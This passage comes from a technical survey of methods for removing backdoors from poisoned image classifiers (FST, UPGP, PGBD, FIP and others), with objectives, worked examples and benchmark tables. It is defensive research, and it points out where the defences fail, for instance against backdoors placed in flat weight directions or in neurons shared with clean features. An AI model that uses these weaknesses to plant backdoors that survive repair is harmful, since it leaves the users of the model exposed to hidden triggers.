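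The BI-BAU paper argues that earlier methods of this kind, including SAU, concentrate on limiting the loss of clean accuracy and overlook how backdoors work. It proposes that perturbed images should behave like real triggered ones. A cat image with the real trigger still looks like a cat, and a clean network would classify it as one, so a perturbed image should fool the backdoored model but keep its true label under a clean model. The defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU uses the model under repair as a stand-in.

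SAU therefore searches for images that both networks misclassify in the same way, whereas BI-BAU, when the target class is unknown, searches for images that the backdoored model misclassifies but the model under repair still classifies correctly. BI-BAU then trains the model under repair on these images with their correct labels, which penalises any wrong answer, even one that differs from the backdoored model's.

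With this version, mean ASR was 1.41% and mean clean accuracy was 85.60%. For SIG, ASR fell to 0.51%, but clean accuracy dropped from 88.81% to 78.29%. Zhu and colleagues expect clean accuracy to drop when the backdoor and the ordinary task rely on overlapping features, as they do in SIG.

### UPGP: protecting clean accuracy by projection

*UPGP* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to address the conflict between removing the backdoor and preserving accuracy. Its "unlearning perturbation" is the change in the network's weights when the network forgets some of its training examples, whereas the perturbations in SAU are changes to the images.

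UPGP first looks for the poisoned examples. Li and colleagues found that weight changes computed from normal examples affect poisoned examples less than normal ones. They trace this to the inner product between the gradients of normal and poisoned examples, which they call unlearning sensitivity. When this inner product is far from zero, a step that removes the backdoor also disturbs the network's ordinary task.

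The method then removes the conflicting part of each step. In the simplest case, with one gradient $g_c$ from normal examples and one gradient $g_u$ for unlearning the backdoor, the projection is

$$g' = g_u - \frac{g_u^{\top} g_c}{\|g_c\|_2^2}\, g_c$$

If $g_c = (1, 0)$ and $g_u = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $g' = (0, 0.8)$. Because $g'$ is perpendicular to $g_c$, a small step along it leaves the loss on the normal examples unchanged to a first approximation. A larger step can still change that loss, and even a small step can change the loss on other clean data if the normal examples don't represent it well. The projection also discards the part of $g_u$ that lies along $g_c$, even if that part would help remove the backdoor, so it should work best when the two tasks use fairly separate directions in the weights.

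Across six attack scenarios and two network architectures, UPGP lowered ASR by an average of 96.34 percentage points and raised R-ACC by 83.68. The difference, about 12.7% of triggered images, is the increase in other wrong answers. The same calculation gives 17.7% for SAU on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 at 10% poisoning, but the experiments differ, so the comparison is rough. UPGP evidently restores most of the correct answers as well as suppressing the target class.

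UPGP's detection step needs a dataset that includes the poisoned examples, so it suits someone who trained a network on untrusted data. Someone who has only a downloaded model and a clean tuning set can use SAU but not UPGP, because they have no poisoned examples to detect.

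## Late 2023: pushing the classifier away from its old weights (FST)

In most tests of FT-SAM and SAU, the attacker planted the backdoor by altering 5% or 10% of the training data. A careful attacker would alter fewer images. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that backdoors survive fine-tuning far more often when the attacker alters fewer images.

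Their own method, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), resets the network's final linear classifier to random weights. It then fine-tunes the whole network, with a penalty if the classifier moves back toward its old weights. The feature extractor therefore has to change too for the network to classify clean images correctly.

### Fine-tuning fails at low poisoning rates

Min and colleagues began with two simple repairs, plain fine-tuning and linear probing, which freezes the feature extractor and retrains only the linear classifier. They chose training settings that kept clean accuracy at a level they considered satisfactory, 92% for CIFAR-10 and 97% for GTSRB.

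Both repairs worked at poisoning rates of 10% and above but failed at 5% and below. This held for ResNet-18 and two larger networks on CIFAR-10, and for ResNet-18 on GTSRB. SSBA was the one exception, because that attack was already fairly weak at low rates before repair.

Min and colleagues propose an explanation based on the features the network computes for triggered images. At a high poisoning rate, these features form a cluster separate from those of clean target-class images, so a classifier retrained on clean images can exclude this cluster from the target class. At a low rate, the two sets of features mix, which they call entanglement, and a classifier that recognises the target class accurately will tend to accept the triggered images too.

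The 10% threshold is less certain than the general trend. In the FT-SAM experiments, the Blended backdoor survived plain fine-tuning at a 10% poisoning rate, even though its triggered images formed a separate cluster. The weights hardly changed in that test. Min and colleagues probably allowed larger changes, since they accepted a loss of about two points of clean accuracy. A separate cluster makes it possible to remove the backdoor, but only if training moves the classifier's decision boundary.

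The trend itself also appears in the FT-SAM tests on SIG and LC and in the BackdoorBench runs.

### Which part of the network has to change

If entanglement is the problem, retraining the classifier should help little, and changing the features should help a lot. Min and colleagues tested this with two more variants of fine-tuning. Both first reset the classifier to random weights. FT-init then trains the whole network, while FE-tuning freezes the random classifier and trains only the feature extractor. The table gives the mean ASR after each repair for CIFAR-10 models with poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

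| Repair | Linear classifier | Feature extractor | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | trained | frozen | 90.91% |
| Plain fine-tuning | trained | trained | 74.36% |
| FT-init | reset, then trained | trained | 52.60% |
| FE-tuning | reset, then frozen | trained | 15.11% |

Linear probing leaves the features unchanged, and nearly every backdoor survives. FE-tuning does the most damage to the backdoor because its random classifier is fixed and puts each class in a new place, so the extractor has to rearrange the features of all the clean images. FT-init starts from the same random classifier but trains it along with the extractor. The old features still separate the classes well, so training can bring the classifier back towards something like its old weights without changing the extractor much.

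FE-tuning lowers clean accuracy by about three points because the classifier's random weights are poorly suited to separating classes and stay fixed while the extractor is trained. On CIFAR-100 the drop is much larger, with mean accuracy falling from 85.44% to 72.26%.

But which variant works better depends on the network. On ResNet-50, FE-tuning again beats FT-init, with a mean ASR of 14.30% against 34.86%. On VGG19-BN it does worse, with 52.58% against 40.69%, and it leaves the ASR of the LC backdoor above 90% at every poisoning rate tested. Forcing the extractor to adapt to a random classifier is therefore not always enough to remove a backdoor. Part of the reason may be that VGG19-BN, unlike the other networks, ends in several linear layers.

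### The objective

FST tries to get the feature changes of FE-tuning without its loss of accuracy. The classifier stays trainable, so it can settle on directions that suit the task, but a penalty keeps it from going back to the old ones. Write $\phi_\theta(x)$ for the features that the extractor, with weights $\theta$, computes from image $x$. Let $w$ be the list of all the classifier's weights and $w^{\text{ori}}$ its values in the backdoored model. FST solves

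$$\min_{\theta,\, w}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{CE}}\big(w^{\top}\phi_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \alpha\, \langle w,\, w^{\text{ori}} \rangle \qquad \text{subject to } \|w\|_2 = C$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the $N$ images of the clean tuning set. The second is the inner product of the new and old classifier weights, which is the sum of each new weight times its old value. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty. $C$ is the norm of the old classifier, $\|w^{\text{ori}}\|_2$, so the defender doesn't have to choose it.

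The constraint on the norm is necessary. Without it, the classifier could make the inner product as negative as it liked by growing in the direction opposite to $w^{\text{ori}}$, and the penalty would eventually swamp the classification loss. With the norm fixed, the inner product depends only on the angle between the two sets of weights. It also has a simple relation to the distance between them:

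$$\|w - w^{\text{ori}}\|_2^2 = 2C^2 - 2\,\langle w,\, w^{\text{ori}} \rangle$$

So lowering the inner product is the same as moving the classifier further from where it was.

The penalty in feature shift tuning (FST) contains no features, despite the name. It acts only on the classifier's weights, so its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is zero. Min and colleagues want to change the features that triggered images produce, but a defender without the trigger can't compute those features, so the penalty uses the classifier's weights as a stand-in.

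The penalty reaches the extractor indirectly, through the classification loss. If $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$ and $w_c$ is that class's part of the classifier, then a step against the gradient pushes the features of an image from class $y$ in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial \phi} = w_y - \sum_c p_c\, w_c$$

Fine-tuning moves the features of each clean sample towards the classifier's current weights for its class and away from a weighted average of the weights for all classes. When the classifier's weights change direction, the clean features follow. The gradient behind this movement vanishes when the network already gives the correct class a probability near 1. FST resets the classifier, which makes the loss high again, so fine-tuning starts with large gradients.

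The inner product sums over all classes without singling out the target class, so one class's weights could stay close to their old values if those of other classes moved far enough to compensate.

### The algorithm and one step by hand

1. The defender keeps the backdoored model's extractor and replaces its classifier with random weights.
2. For each batch of clean images, the program computes the gradient of the whole objective for both parts of the network.
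3. It moves $\theta$ and $w$ one step against their gradients.
4. It rescales $w$ so that its norm is $C$ again, and takes the next batch.

Min and colleagues repeat this for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 15 on the other datasets. For CIFAR-10, they tune on 1,000 images in batches of 128, so the whole repair takes about 80 updates.

A classifier with two weights can illustrate the effects of the penalty and the rescaling. Suppose the old weights were $w^{\text{ori}} = (3, 4)$, so $C = 5$, and the reset puts the classifier at $w = (5, 0)$. The inner product of the old and new weights is 15, and the cosine of the angle between them is $15/25 = 0.6$. Suppose the gradient of the classification loss is $(0.1,\, -0.2)$, so a gradient descent step moves the classifier back towards the old weights. The learning rate is 1, far larger than in practice, to make the changes easy to see.

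Without the penalty, the step gives $(4.9,\, 0.2)$. Rescaling to length 5 gives about $(5.00,\, 0.20)$. The cosine with the old weights has risen to 0.63, so the classifier is moving back toward them.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty's gradient is $\alpha\, w^{\text{ori}} = (0.3,\, 0.4)$ and the total gradient is $(0.4,\, 0.2)$. The step gives $(4.6,\, -0.2)$, which has length 4.60. Rescaling gives about $(5.00,\, -0.22)$, and the cosine falls to 0.56.

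The penalty has the same gradient at every step, while the gradient of the classification loss shrinks as the network relearns to classify the clean images. The classifier's weights stop changing direction when the two gradients balance. In experiments without the rescaling step, the method took longer to remove the backdoors and was less stable.

### Why the triggered features don't simply follow

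FST's objective does not rule out a repaired network with a fully working backdoor, because the features of triggered images could move along with those of clean ones. For example, if the extractor swapped two of its features and the classifier swapped the corresponding weights, the classifier would have moved away from its old weights, but every image would get the same scores as before, with or without the trigger.

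An exact swap of two features is possible in principle, but a few dozen small steps computed from clean images are unlikely to produce one. The old extractor turned the trigger into features that matched the old weights of the target class. Once the classifier has changed, fine-tuning would have to rebuild that match, and no image in the clean tuning set requires it. Updates to the extractor change triggered features only as a side effect, to the extent that triggered and clean images depend on the same weights.

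But entanglement makes the side effect larger, because triggered images then share features with clean images of the target class. When the target class moves, those shared features should move with it. There is some evidence of this on GTSRB, where ASR rose again during longer runs of both FT-init and FE-tuning. FE-tuning keeps the classifier frozen at its random values, so the rise can't come from a return to the old classifier. The extractor must have realigned triggered features with the target class. ASR stayed low throughout the longer runs of FST.

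An attack that deliberately entangles clean and triggered features is a harder test for FST. The attacker controls the training and uses a second network to make the two sets of features as alike as possible. Min and colleagues rebuilt one such attack from its published description, since its code was not available, and tested it with two triggers, a patch and the Hello Kitty overlay, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%. FST reduced ASR to 0.73% or less in all six cases and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points. Even deliberately mixed features evidently contain enough trigger-specific information for FST to break the link between the trigger and the target class.

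Min and colleagues don't report robust accuracy, so these tests can't establish where the triggered features went. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, a 2024 paper by the same group, examines whether the extractor still responds to the trigger.

### Results at low poisoning rates

In the main tests, FST reduced the mean ASR to 0.52% on CIFAR-10, 0.41% on GTSRB and 0.19% on Tiny ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Min and colleagues used ResNet-18 models and 2% of the training data as the clean tuning set. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they used 5% clean data and a Swin Transformer, a large image network, pre-trained on ImageNet.

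The next table gives clean accuracy / ASR in per cent for three further settings, each averaged over 9 to 19 backdoors. Nearly all of these backdoors have poisoning rates between 0.3% and 5%.

| Dataset and network | No defence | FT-SAM (simplified) | FT-init | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 93.83 / 88.20 | 90.76 / 13.21 | 92.84 / 34.86 | 92.37 / 2.68 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19-BN | 91.53 / 90.13 | 85.55 / 25.90 | 85.30 / 40.69 | 87.15 / 6.18 |
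| CIFAR-100, Swin | 85.44 / 87.40 | 82.96 / 66.24 | 80.25 / 0.38 | 80.01 / 0.34 |

FST has the lowest ASR in all three rows, but it lowers clean accuracy by between 1.5 points (ResNet-50) and 5.4 points (CIFAR-100), which is a substantial loss.

In the CIFAR-100 row, FT-init does as well as FST despite having no penalty, so resetting the classifier was enough there. Min and colleagues note that FT-init is generally more effective on the large pre-trained network than on ResNet-18. For the smaller networks, the penalty makes a large difference.

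FST initially performed worse on VGG19-BN. Min and colleagues suspected that the network's extra linear layers were the cause and extended the penalty to each of them, replacing $\alpha\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$ with $\alpha\sum_i \langle w_i, w_i^{\text{ori}}\rangle$. This improved the results without lowering clean accuracy, but the ASR was still 18.28% for SIG at a 1% poisoning rate and 13.09% for LC at 0.5%. Clean-label attacks were also the hardest to remove on ResNet-50. The ASR remained 17.22% for LC at the 0.5% rate and 9.82% for SIG, where clean accuracy also fell by 5.5 points. In these attacks every poisoned image belongs to the target class, so the network may well learn the trigger and the class from the same features.

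FST also works at high poisoning rates, where plain fine-tuning can be enough. In 24 tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with 10% to 30% of the data poisoned, the ASR after FST was at most 3.33%.

FST needs little data and computing time. It still worked with tuning sets as small as 50 images. On the same tuning set, 10 epochs of FST take a twentieth as many gradient computations as 100 epochs of FT-SAM, which computes two gradients per update.

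### Backdoors designed to blend in

Adaptive-Blend is an attack designed to keep triggered images from forming a separate cluster. Besides the usual poisoned images, the attacker adds "regularisation" images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then can't rely on the trigger alone and learns to combine it with the image's ordinary content. In the basic version, the attacker alters only 150 images of each kind, out of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

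| Attack | Regularisation images | No defence | FST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Blend | 150 | 94.86 / 83.03 | 94.35 / 1.37 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 300 | 94.12 / 68.99 | 92.29 / 1.39 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 150 | 94.55 / 96.77 | 93.58 / 0.28 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 450 | 94.52 / 54.23 | 91.41 / 5.42 |

The figures are again clean accuracy / ASR in per cent. Adaptive-Patch is the same attack with small patches as the trigger. With more regularisation images, the backdoor becomes less reliable, but repairing the model lowers clean accuracy more, by up to about three points. One would expect this if FST has to disturb more of the ordinary features to reach the backdoor.

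FST doesn't work equally well on every network. On VGG19-BN, it only reduced the ASR of Adaptive-Blend from 66.84% to 45.44%, the worst result in any of these tests, while the simplified FT-SAM reduced it to 14.57%. None of these attacks was designed to evade FST, and some attacks published in 2026 survive it.

### How fair the comparison is

Zhu and colleagues had not yet released the code for FT-SAM, so Min and colleagues wrote a simplified version that replaces the optimiser in plain fine-tuning with SAM. They also raised the radius $\rho$ from 2 to 8 on CIFAR-10 and from 8 to 10 on GTSRB, because the original values did not remove the backdoors. FT-SAM's weakness at low rates may therefore come from the reimplementation.

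Later tests by another group make that less likely. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, Adithya A, Samavedam and colleagues (2025) ran FT-SAM on PreAct-ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning. It removed BadNets and WaNet but left SIG with an ASR of 37.50%, Blended with 49.67% and the Trojan attack with 88.12%. Zhu and colleagues had reported a mean ASR of 3.21% at the same poisoning rate. The difference is large enough that a defender who expects a low poisoning rate shouldn't rely on the original figure.

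Some of the printed averages in the FST paper are wrong. The CIFAR-10 table gives I-BAU a mean ASR of 54.46%, but the individual results average about 21%. For FE-tuning on CIFAR-100, the printed mean is 32.56%, but the nine results average 0.33%, apparently because of an extra multiplication by 100. FST still beats I-BAU by a wide margin on CIFAR-10, though a narrower one than the printed average suggests. On CIFAR-100, FE-tuning removes the backdoors as completely as FST and is worse only in clean accuracy.

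An independent test by Song and colleagues supports FST on the clean-label attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 2% clean data, FST reduced ASR to 0.36% for LC and 1.70% for SIG, while overall accuracy fell by 0.40 and 0.78 points respectively. No class's accuracy fell by more than 2.77 points. RNP, a neuron-locating defence they also tested, did well on SIG, but on LC it left an ASR of 9.25% and lowered one class's accuracy by 13.8 points. For each method, Song and colleagues picked the most accurate version whose ASR was at most 10%. This choice requires the trigger, so a real defender might do somewhat worse.

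### Moving all the weights away

FST keeps only the classifier away from its old values. D3, a method from 2025, moves the whole network's weights away from those of the backdoored model, under a constraint meant to preserve accuracy. Song and colleagues tested D3 against the BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware attacks. On CIFAR-10, it reduced ASR to below 1% for all three and lost at most 0.61 percentage points of accuracy.

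CIFAR-100 was harder. ASR stayed at or below 2.06%, but clean accuracy fell by more than seven points for BadNets and WaNet. For Input-Aware, overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points while the worst-affected class lost 25 points. Moving far from the backdoored weights reliably removed the backdoor in these tests, but it can also discard what the network had learned about particular classes. Song and colleagues tested FST only on CIFAR-10, so its effect on single classes in a dataset with many classes is unknown.

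### PGBD: constraining the activations directly

If the aim is to change features, a defender could also put the constraint on the features themselves. Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD), the method that Adithya A and colleagues propose, does this using clean images alone. For each class $c$, the defender computes a prototype $P_c$, roughly the average activation of that class's clean images in the last convolutional layer. The direction from class $c$ to the target class $t$ is then

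$$V_c = P_t - P_c$$

The trigger should push an image of class $c$ roughly along $V_c$, since the network then assigns it to class $t$. Adithya A and colleagues checked this on a backdoored network with the real trigger and found that the actual shift was closely aligned with $V_c$ in the later layers. The assumption is only that triggered images move towards the target class's cluster, not necessarily that they land in or near it.

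PGBD adds a penalty to the classification loss during fine-tuning:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \frac{\nabla L_p \cdot V_c}{\|\nabla L_p\|\,\|V_c\|}, \qquad L_p = \|f(x) - P_c\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation of a clean image and $\lambda$ is usually 10. The gradient of $L_p$ with respect to the activation is $2(f(x) - P_c)$, so the penalty is the cosine of the angle between the image's displacement from its class prototype, $f(x) - P_c$, and the target class direction.

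With two-dimensional activations, let $P_c = (1, 1)$ and $P_t = (4, 5)$, so $V_c = (3, 4)$. An image at $(2, 1)$ is displaced by $(1, 0)$. The cosine is $3/5 = 0.6$, which adds 6 to the loss. If fine-tuning moves the image to $(1, 0)$, on the other side of its prototype, the cosine becomes $-0.8$, which lowers the loss by 8. The cosine ignores the length of the displacement, so an image very close to its prototype gets the same penalty as one far away in the same direction.

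The basic method needs to know the target class. Adithya A and colleagues suggest either inferring it with Neural Cleanse or using a slower variant that treats each class in turn as the target. Averaged over datasets, this variant left ASR below 4% for each of eight triggers, but its clean accuracy was usually somewhat lower than the basic method's. They also map the prototypes into the feature space of DINO, a large pre-trained vision model, which helps preserve accuracy.

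Their CIFAR-10 results at 1% poisoning, again as clean accuracy / ASR in per cent, are as follows:

| Attack | No defence | I-BAU | FT-SAM | PGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.34 / 88.93 | 89.56 / 1.81 | 92.26 / 1.14 | 90.66 / 0.82 |
| Trojan | 93.00 / 100.00 | 63.85 / 10.42 | 93.04 / 88.12 | 83.60 / 6.76 |
| Blended | 93.06 / 92.94 | 81.54 / 2.31 | 93.03 / 49.67 | 86.11 / 4.87 |
| SIG | 92.90 / 89.04 | 89.23 / 18.03 | 93.17 / 37.50 | 87.18 / 0.31 |
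| WaNet | 89.98 / 97.60 | 90.90 / 1.30 | 93.68 / 0.12 | 88.54 / 2.36 |
| Input-Aware | 90.49 / 91.01 | 91.48 / 10.23 | 93.05 / 8.02 | 89.43 / 2.68 |

PGBD lowers ASR most consistently, but it loses 4.4 points of clean accuracy on average and more than nine on the Trojan model. On Tiny ImageNet, it left ASRs between 14% and 21% and lost 9 to 16 points of accuracy. FT-SAM kept most of the accuracy there but left all three backdoors with ASRs above 67%.

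Adithya A and colleagues also tested ordinary objects as triggers (sunglasses, a tattoo and a face mask) in face recognisers trained on pictures of celebrities. PGBD reduced ASR to below 5% for all three. For sunglasses, though, clean accuracy fell from 93.33% to 71.67%, a loss few users would accept, yet the repair still gets 0.86 out of 1 on their combined score.

These tests don't include FST as a baseline, so they don't show whether constraining activations works better than constraining the classifier. PGBD's constraint is more direct, but unlike FST, PGBD needs either a correct guess of the target class or a longer search through all the classes.

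*Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) moves the constraint to the network's output. The defender fine-tunes on clean images to widen the gap between the scores of the backdoor class and those of the other classes. In tests, the method also worked against backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the network by pruning it or storing its weights with fewer digits.

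## 2024: smoothing the loss with Fisher information (FIP)

FT-SAM looks for flat regions of the loss by perturbing the weights at every step. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) has the same aim but penalises sharpness directly in the loss. Its method, Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP), adds a second penalty to protect the weights that clean predictions depend on. FIP grew out of the same group's Natural Gradient Fine-tuning (NGF), which repairs only the last layer (*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023).

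### Measuring sharpness with the Hessian

The gradient $g$ gives the slope of the loss for each weight. The Hessian $H$ is a square matrix that records how those slopes change as the weights move. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the second derivative $\partial^2 L / \partial\theta_i \partial\theta_j$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights. Close to $\theta$, the loss is approximately

$$L(\theta + \epsilon) \approx L(\theta) + \epsilon^{\top} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \epsilon^{\top} H \epsilon$$

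The Hessian $H$ has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The loss curves upwards in directions with positive eigenvalues and downwards in those with negative ones. Karim and colleagues summarise sharpness with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, and the trace, $\text{Tr}(H)$, which is the sum of the diagonal entries and also of all the eigenvalues.

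At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so the worst perturbation of length $\rho$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$. For small perturbations, $\lambda_{\max}$ therefore measures the same thing as the sharpness that SAM reduces. With $\rho = 0.1$, the loss rises by about 0.1 if $\lambda_{\max}$ is 20 and by about 3 if it is 600.

Those two values are close to the group's measurements on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. A clean network had a $\lambda_{\max}$ of 20.1, while networks with BadNets, Blended, Trojan or Input-Aware backdoors had values from 564 to 716. The difference appeared late in training, after the networks had learned both the clean images and the trigger. Karim and colleagues conclude that a backdoored model ends in a sharper minimum because it has to fit two kinds of data, and that moving the model to a flatter minimum should remove the backdoor.

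Their measurements for BadNets show sharpness and ASR falling together. The row for plain fine-tuning comes from the 2023 paper.

| Model | $\lambda_{\max}$ | $\text{Tr}(H)$ | ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 573.8 | 6,625.8 | 100 | 92.96 |
| After plain fine-tuning | 4.42 | 25.36 | 4.87 | 85.92 |
| After ANP | 8.42 | 45.36 | 6.87 | 86.92 |
| After FIP | 2.79 | 16.94 | 1.86 | 89.32 |

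Plain fine-tuning and even pruning also end in flat regions of the loss, so flatness is not unique to methods designed to produce it. All three repaired models are flatter than the clean network, but none is as accurate.

The way the group measured the Hessian makes the link harder to interpret. According to the appendix of the 2024 paper, they used a single batch of 200 training images, including triggered ones, with their true labels. A backdoored model assigns triggered images to the target class, so its loss on them is very high under their true labels, and the model is far from a minimum of the loss whose curvature the group reports. Once a repair restores the correct answers, that loss falls, and its curvature may well fall too. Part of the drop in $\lambda_{\max}$ could therefore simply reflect the drop in ASR. The 2023 paper gives the same starting values but describes the data as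 the clean training set, which leaves some doubt about which data the group used.

### Evidence that backdoors can sit in flat directions

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) argues nearly the opposite. A backdoor has to preserve the model's predictions on clean data. Moving the weights in a direction where the clean loss curves sharply would disturb those predictions, so a stealthy backdoor should lie mostly in flat directions.

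They tested this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the exact Hessian, using shrunken images of handwritten digits. They trained it on clean data and then added a Blended backdoor at a 2% poisoning rate, so the difference between the two sets of weights came from adding the backdoor. This difference lay much more in flat directions than the clean weights did. The gradients showed the same pattern. Reaching 90% of the squared gradient took the 208 sharpest directions for clean images and the 1,605 sharpest for triggered images.

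Lyons Keenan and colleagues warn that larger networks may behave differently, and so may a network that learns the backdoor from the start. But other evidence supports them. Granziol and Flynn cite work in which attackers wrote a backdoor directly into the weights and obtained Hessian eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller. An attacker who controls the weights can evidently avoid the sharpness that FIP is meant to remove.

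The two views are closer than they look. In their detection experiments, Lyons Keenan and colleagues also noticed that the loss on triggered images rises more when the weights are perturbed, perhaps because backdoors are more fragile than ordinary features. A backdoor could therefore be sharp for triggered images and flat for clean ones, which are the only images a defender has.

### The Fisher information matrix and NGF

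Computing the Hessian of a whole network at every step would take far too long. Both NGF and FIP use the Fisher information matrix instead, which needs only first derivatives. Let $p_y(x;\theta)$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$ of image $x$. Then

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ \nabla_\theta \log p_y(x;\theta)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_y(x;\theta)^{\top} \Big]$$

Each diagonal entry is the squared derivative of $\log p_y$ with respect to one weight, averaged over the clean tuning set. A large entry means that small changes to that weight strongly affect the predictions on clean images.

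NGF uses $F$ to choose the direction of each step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, F^{-1} \nabla_\theta L$$

with $\alpha$ as the learning rate. Ordinary gradient descent looks for the largest fall in the loss for a given change in the weights. This update, the natural gradient, looks for the largest fall for a given change in the predicted probabilities, so it takes longer steps in directions that hardly affect them. Inverting $F$ is feasible only for a small part of the network. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 model has 5,120 weights, so its $F$ has about 26 million entries, whereas $F$ for the whole network would have over 100 trillion.

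Karim and colleagues therefore froze the feature extractor and tuned only the last layer. Across 13 attacks on CIFAR-10, NGF lowered ASR by an average of 95.01 points and clean accuracy by 3.33. It took 38 seconds, compared with 78 for plain fine-tuning of the whole network. Ordinary gradient descent on the same layer left ASR between 93% and 99% on the four attacks they examined most closely.

Slow progress explains this failure better than their account, which is that gradient descent gets trapped in a bad local minimum when only one layer can change. That account can't be right for a linear last layer. With the features fixed, the classification loss is convex in the layer's weights, so every local minimum is also a global one. When they extended the training from 100 to 2,500 epochs, ASR dropped to 7.13% for Blended and 0.26% for SIG, though it was still 82.34% for BadNets. Min and colleagues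 got ASR below 5% at a poisoning rate of 10% by retraining only the classifier with ordinary gradient descent. They used learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7, compared with 0.01 in the NGF tests.

### The FIP objective

FIP goes back to repairing the whole network. Karim and colleagues start from an ideal objective, the classification loss plus the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, $L(\theta) + \lambda_{\max}(H)$. They then replace the eigenvalue with something cheaper in two steps:

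$$\lambda_{\max}(H) \le \text{Tr}(H) \approx \text{Tr}(F)$$

The trace of $F$ is easy to interpret. It is the sum of the average squared derivatives, so

$$\text{Tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \big\| \nabla_\theta \log p_y(x;\theta) \big\|_2^2$$

This is the squared length of the gradient for each clean image, averaged over the images. Penalising it favours weights at which the gradients for individual images are small.

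That penalty alone would allow large changes throughout the network and so reduce clean accuracy. The second penalty ties each weight to its old value, more or less tightly depending on how much clean predictions rely on it:

$$L_r = \sum_i \bar{F}_{ii}\, (\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is the list of weights in the backdoored model and $\bar{F}$ is the Fisher matrix at those weights. The program computes $\bar{F}$ once from the clean tuning set and then keeps it fixed. The complete objective is

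$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \eta_F\, \text{Tr}(F) + \frac{\eta_r}{2}\, L_r$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments used $\eta_F = 0.001$, $\eta_r = 5$ and 50 epochs of fine-tuning on 500 images, or 1% of the training set. To save time, the program applies the gradient of $\text{Tr}(F)$ only every tenth update.

Suppose two weights have Fisher entries of 0.4 and 0.001. Moving the first by 0.1 adds $2.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.01$ to the loss, and moving the second by the same amount adds 0.000025. The second weight can move 20 times as far as the first for the same increase in loss.

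The two penalties conflict. Reducing the trace penalty means making predictions depend less on the weights, which usually requires large weight changes, but $L_r$ penalises changes to the weights that matter most for clean images. The combined penalty is therefore lowest when fine-tuning reaches a flatter region mainly by changing weights that hardly affect predictions on clean images. If Lyons Keenan and colleagues are right about where backdoors lie, $L_r$ only weakly restricts changes to the backdoor's weights.

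Weights that are free to move still need a gradient to change them. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean image gets no gradient, as in plain fine-tuning, because its incoming weights affect none of the three terms. $L_r$ also protects weights that clean and triggered images share, and the backdoor along with them. An attacker could exploit this by making the two tasks use the same neurons, as in the pruning-aware attack.

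### Fast FIP: tuning only the singular values

Karim and colleagues use a faster version, Fast FIP, for their main results. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes the weight matrix of a layer as

$$\theta_i = U_i\, \Sigma_i\, V_i^{\top}$$

The columns of $V_i$ are patterns in the layer's input, the columns of $U_i$ are the matching patterns in its output, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma_i$ holds the singular values, which set how strongly the layer passes each pattern on. Fast FIP freezes $U_i$ and $V_i$ and learns only a shift $\delta_i$ in the singular values:

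$$\hat\theta_i = U_i\; \text{diag}\big(\max(0,\, \sigma_i + \delta_i)\big)\; V_i^{\top}$$

If a layer's first singular value is 4 and Fast FIP shifts it by $-3$, the layer passes on the corresponding pattern a quarter as strongly as before. Fast FIP can weaken, strengthen or switch off patterns the layer already uses, but it can't create new ones.

Tuning only the singular values greatly reduces the number of parameters to tune. Karim and colleagues give the example of a convolutional layer with 128 input channels, 256 output channels and 5 by 5 filters. The layer has $256 \times 128 \times 5 \times 5 = 819{,}200$ weights, but when these are arranged as a matrix with 256 rows and 3,200 columns, the matrix has only 256 singular values.

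Fast FIP may also avoid the problem of silent neurons. Each row of the matrix holds the weights of one output channel, and changing a singular value generally changes every row a little. Fine-tuning on clean images can therefore change a backdoor neuron that those images never activate, because its weights share singular values with the weights of neurons they do activate. Karim and colleagues don't make this argument, but it would help explain why Fast FIP removes backdoors at least as well as the version that tunes every weight.

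### What each penalty contributes

The next table averages their results over eight attacks on CIFAR-10. All figures except the running times are percentages.

| Version | ASR | ACC | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.7 | 91.9 | – |
| FIP, all weights | 1.8 | 89.1 | 91.7 |
| Fast FIP | 1.5 | 89.6 | 20.8 |
| Fast FIP without $\text{Tr}(F)$ | 4.6 | 90.0 | 14.4 |
| Fast FIP without $L_r$ | 1.4 | 86.9 | 18.6 |

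$L_r$ does its job well. It preserves almost three points of clean accuracy at practically no cost in ASR.

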